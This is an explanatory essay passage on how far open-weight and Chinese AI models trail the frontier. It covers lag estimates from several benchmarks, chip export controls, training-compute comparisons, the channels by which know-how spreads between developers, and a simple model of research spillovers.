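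A change of method can also disrupt learning, as new models did at Lockheed and in the car plant, but in AI the arrival of reasoning models coincided with faster progress. Their arrival may also have helped competitors catch up. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched several of its scores about 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between the best closed models and the best downloadable ones was smallest around then. One plausible reason is that the leaders' long experience of pretraining was less useful in the new kind of training, much as only part of Lockheed's experience carried over to the L-1011-500.

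Chip export controls look more like a wartime shortage. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, regardless of how well individual Chinese developers are doing. In principle, this makes the controls a good natural experiment, but there is little data for comparison. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Because these figures begin after the controls did, they can't show what the gap would have been without them.

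Estimates of training compute give a rough idea of how much a compute shortage could matter. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 11 times as high, at 6.6 × 10^25. If compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 6-fold, effective compute grows 30-fold a year. A developer with the same methods and an eleventh of the compute would then be eight to nine months behind (ln 11.4 / ln 30 = 0.72 years). Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 2 points lower on the index.

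So Moonshot seems to have made up for some of the missing compute. It may have had better methods, learned from American models, or tuned its model to the benchmarks. The low compute figure doesn't prove a shortage, because OpenAI, which has no trouble buying chips, trained its own downloadable model, gpt-oss-120b, with about 4.9 × 10^24 operations.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models provide the best measurements of how quickly other developers catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached it. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index, and Mozilla does so with METR's time horizons. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks to measure the time between a closed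 model first crossing a given score and an open model doing so.

Other measurements cover a single subject or model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* examines cybersecurity, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

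| Source | What it measures | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | Best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model on the same day (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Capability index, average from January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
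| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks | About 8 months |

The lag is nearly twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't download. This suggests that some open-weight developers train on public test questions or tune their models to them. But the private figure may be too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host lowers the score. OpenAI has also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could inflate the closed models' scores. The longer lags are probably the better guide to work unlike any benchmark, since developers have had less chance to prepare for such work.

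It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it has grown since R1 on both private and public benchmarks. On Raschka's index, the lag at release fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, though it was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out before R1. The first analysis appears to stop in spring 2026, before the two newest Kimi models, so the gap may have widened and then narrowed. Raschka's figure also rises by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so it went from 64 days on 4 November to 93 by 3 December.

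Amazon can buy American chips freely, yet its best open-weight model trails the frontier by almost twice as much as Moonshot's, so chip supply can't be the only thing that determines how far behind a developer is. Every lag in the table is a minimum, because the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

### How knowledge reaches competitors

Published papers are the simplest way for knowledge to spread between AI developers. A developer that reads about a method can use it in its next training run without repeating the experiments that led to it. Released weights transfer more, because another developer can continue training from them and benefit from the compute already used, even without knowing how the training data was selected and prepared.

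A developer can also distill a competitor's model by paying for access and training on a large number of its answers, even when the competitor publishes nothing. The leader's model has to exist first, so distillation is better for closing a gap than for taking the lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, list both distillation and the theft of algorithms and models as ways Chinese companies gain from American ones.

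Hiring spreads unwritten know-how between companies, and job interviews can spread some of it even when nobody changes employer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join. He writes that once a few had done so, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and it concerns responsible practices rather than training methods.

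No one seems to have measured how much each channel contributes to spillovers. The lag between a leading developer and a follower can't show this, because the follower would also improve through its own research and cheaper chips. Thornton and Thompson had the same difficulty in their study of wartime shipyards.

### Why one firm's record predicts little

Suppose developer A has done 90 units of research and developer B has done 10, and that algorithmic efficiency is proportional to the research a developer can draw on (an experience exponent of 1). If each learned only from its own work, A's methods would be nine times as efficient as B's. If efficiency grew 6-fold a year, B would be about 15 months behind.

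If half of each developer's research also counts for the other, A can draw on 90 + 5 = 95 units and B on 10 + 45 = 55. A's methods are then only 1.7 times as efficient as B's, and B is less than four months behind. The one-half share is invented, but it gives a lag close to several of those in the table.

B's own research is now a poor guide to its progress. If B doubles its research to 20 units while A does nothing, an experience curve based on B's record predicts that B's efficiency will double, but it rises by only 18%. If B stops work and A triples its total to 270 units, the curve predicts no change, but the methods available to B become 2.6 times as efficient. An analyst who fitted a curve to B's history would attribute gains from A's research to B's small programme and greatly overestimate the learning rate.

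A leading developer's own record is also a poor guide to its progress when the leaders are close together. If four developers have each done 25 units of research, and half of each one's work again reaches the others, each can draw on 62.5 units, of which 37.5 came from the other three. A pause at one developer therefore stops only part of its progress. The record is a much better guide for A, which did most of the research in the first example.

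Adding up the research of the whole industry avoids the mistake, but the effect of that total is hard to separate from the effect of time. For a company behind the frontier, the practical forecast is the frontier's trend delayed by the company's lag. This forecast could fail if the leading companies kept their best models private for longer, because competitors couldn't distill models they couldn't access.

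Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that slowing American AI companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. This effect depends on slowing research as well as training runs. Larsen, Lifland and Westover warn that if companies keep improving algorithms while a limit stops them from using the results, the new algorithms can leak or be stolen, and a competitor without a limit could use them in a model first.
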